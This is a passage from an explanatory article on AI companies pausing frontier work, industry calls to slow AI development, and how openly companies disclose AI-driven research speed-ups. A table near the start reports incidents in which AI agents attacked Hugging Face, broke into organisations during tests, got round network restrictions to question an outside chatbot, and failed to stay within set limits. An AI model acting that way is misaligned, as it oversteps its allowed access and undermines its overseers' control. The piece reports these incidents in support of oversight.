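| OpenAI, August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | It finished training two more internal models by October |
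| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got round network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within set limits in internal tests.

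These decisions show that managers can still stop valuable work at short notice, even in a very competitive industry. But each followed a visible failure, and a discovery that was dangerous as soon as somebody made it would leave no time for such a pause. The first two pauses were also short, and they did not stop progress as a whole. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, in the middle of the period METR was studying.

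Companies also have a reason not to pause for longer by themselves. Anthropic has argued that one company stopping alone would mostly change who was leading. It wants a way for companies everywhere to slow down and verify that others are too. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed.

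About 1,337 employees of AI companies then signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to Clark, they included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The signatories have influence because their employers still need them, and they may have less in a few years if their work succeeds.

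### Could civilization become better at choosing?

Kulveit thinks Barnett and his co-authors are wrong to assume that humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is today. He argues that civilization is gradually starting to act more like a single agent with intentions, and that such a civilization could choose its path through the tech tree. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who automate human labour as fast as they can.

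Critics doubt that this can happen in time. States and international law took centuries to develop, but METR's figures suggest important decisions about AI may come within a few years. AI could help by translating, drafting agreements and checking compliance, but only if governments trust it to do so.

Coordination also requires people outside the companies to know what is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

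Anthropic has committed to treating a doubling of its pace of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

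METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

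Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators permanent access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could then notice such a gap much sooner, but they can help governments act on it only if the company lets them report what they find.
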